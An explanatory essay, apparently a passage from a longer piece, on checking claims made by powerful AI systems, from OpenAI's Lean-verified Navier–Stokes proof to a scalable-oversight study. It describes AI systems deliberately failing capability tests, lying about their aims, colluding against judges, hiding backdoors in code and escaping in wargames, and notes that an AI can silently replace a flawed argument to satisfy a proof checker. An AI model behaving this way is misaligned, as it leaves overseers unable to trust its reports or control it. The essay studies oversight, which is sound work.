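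In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. For now, people have good reason to believe the theorem but hardly any idea why it is true. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could advance the field after some serious rewriting.

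The Lean version also verified less than many readers assumed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the original paper. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the bound and its proof both differ. They argue that Lean has confirmed the theorem but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

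They give a small example. Someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, although the true value is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it supplied a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that has to keep trying until Lean accepts something will repair or replace a bad argument, and Lean's final check can't reveal the change.

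Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a single method that works for all texts, but people can still compare one lemma at a time, as Bastounis and colleagues did. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

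On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results OpenAI published in August came with complete formal proofs in Lean. Many of the October results also came with Lean proofs, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company promised to add more as they became available. Until a manuscript has a formal proof or an expert has worked through it, readers have no independent confirmation of the result.

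Outside mathematicians have been slow to confirm the October results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted at the time that outside mathematicians had yet to assess the results. It also said a new advisory group had confirmed them, but the other reports say only that the group advised on how to release them. At a meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians were still complaining that the AI companies' papers were almost impenetrable, and the results had apparently not been generally confirmed by then.

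That week OpenAI also said its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. If the proof exists in a formal language, OpenAI could in principle use the method that would protect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to convince everyone that its proof is valid without publishing any of it.

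A valid proof doesn't show who found it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but it had found them in existing papers (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced nearly all of the October 2026 results from a single prompt, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. To measure an entity's power, and not just collect true theorems from it, an observer has to give it new problems and watch what help it gets.

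### When the overseer has to use judgement

Most of what people want to know about a powerful AI system can't be proved mathematically, so a weaker overseer has to judge it by less exact means. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well this works by having language models play four games in which one model tries to do something it shouldn't and another tries to stop it. The paper measured the models' general ability with chess-style ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model rated 400 points below another should win about one vote in 11.

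| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in an invented scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. All the rates generally fall as the gap widens.

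These figures come from lines the researchers fitted to the results, and they already assume that the overseer gets the best available help. The overseer can supervise a slightly stronger model, which supervises a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Whether more steps help depends on the game. In Debate, greater general ability improved the judges and did little for the debaters, which favours oversight. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, although mostly because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work rather than because they hid the flaws better.

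The games are simplified, and the researchers had told the models to act as adversaries. A system with its own reasons to deceive might do better or worse, and two debaters might collude against the judge. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements independently, and the models are now well over a year old, so the exact percentages matter less than their downward trend.

In the network test, by contrast, the verifier would do just as well against a prover 4,000 points above her. The claim is exact, and if it is false, the prover lacks information it needs. An overseer looking for a saboteur has no such guarantee and has to outwit it.

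### Claims about power and claims about aims

An observer can therefore check a claim about an entity's power if she can state the claim exactly and pose problems that the entity could solve only if it had that power. For example, the entity might claim that it can factor huge numbers, play a game perfectly or prove a theorem that no one has been able to prove. If it passes the test, she has a lower bound on its capability that doesn't depend on its honesty. If it fails, she doesn't have an upper bound, because it could have failed deliberately.

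Claims about aims mostly fail both conditions. If the entity says it wants people to flourish, somebody has to define flourishing exactly, and the definition may leave out what people care about, much as a Lean proof can be valid and still not be the argument in the paper. Even with a perfect definition, an entity that lies about its aims can give the same answers as an honest one, because it knows everything the honest one would know. A prover that bluffs about the networks, by contrast, has to guess which one the verifier picked.

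The developers of an AI system can check a little more, because they have its program. For example, they could ask for a formal proof that the program never sends a message without permission, and check the proof without understanding how the program thinks. Such a proof may not exist, since Legg showed that some true claims about very capable programs cannot be proved. The developers would also have to make sure that the program they had checked was the one running, and that "message" covered every way of getting information out, including ways they had never thought of. Even then, the proof would only establish a limit on what the system could do, and would not show what it wanted.
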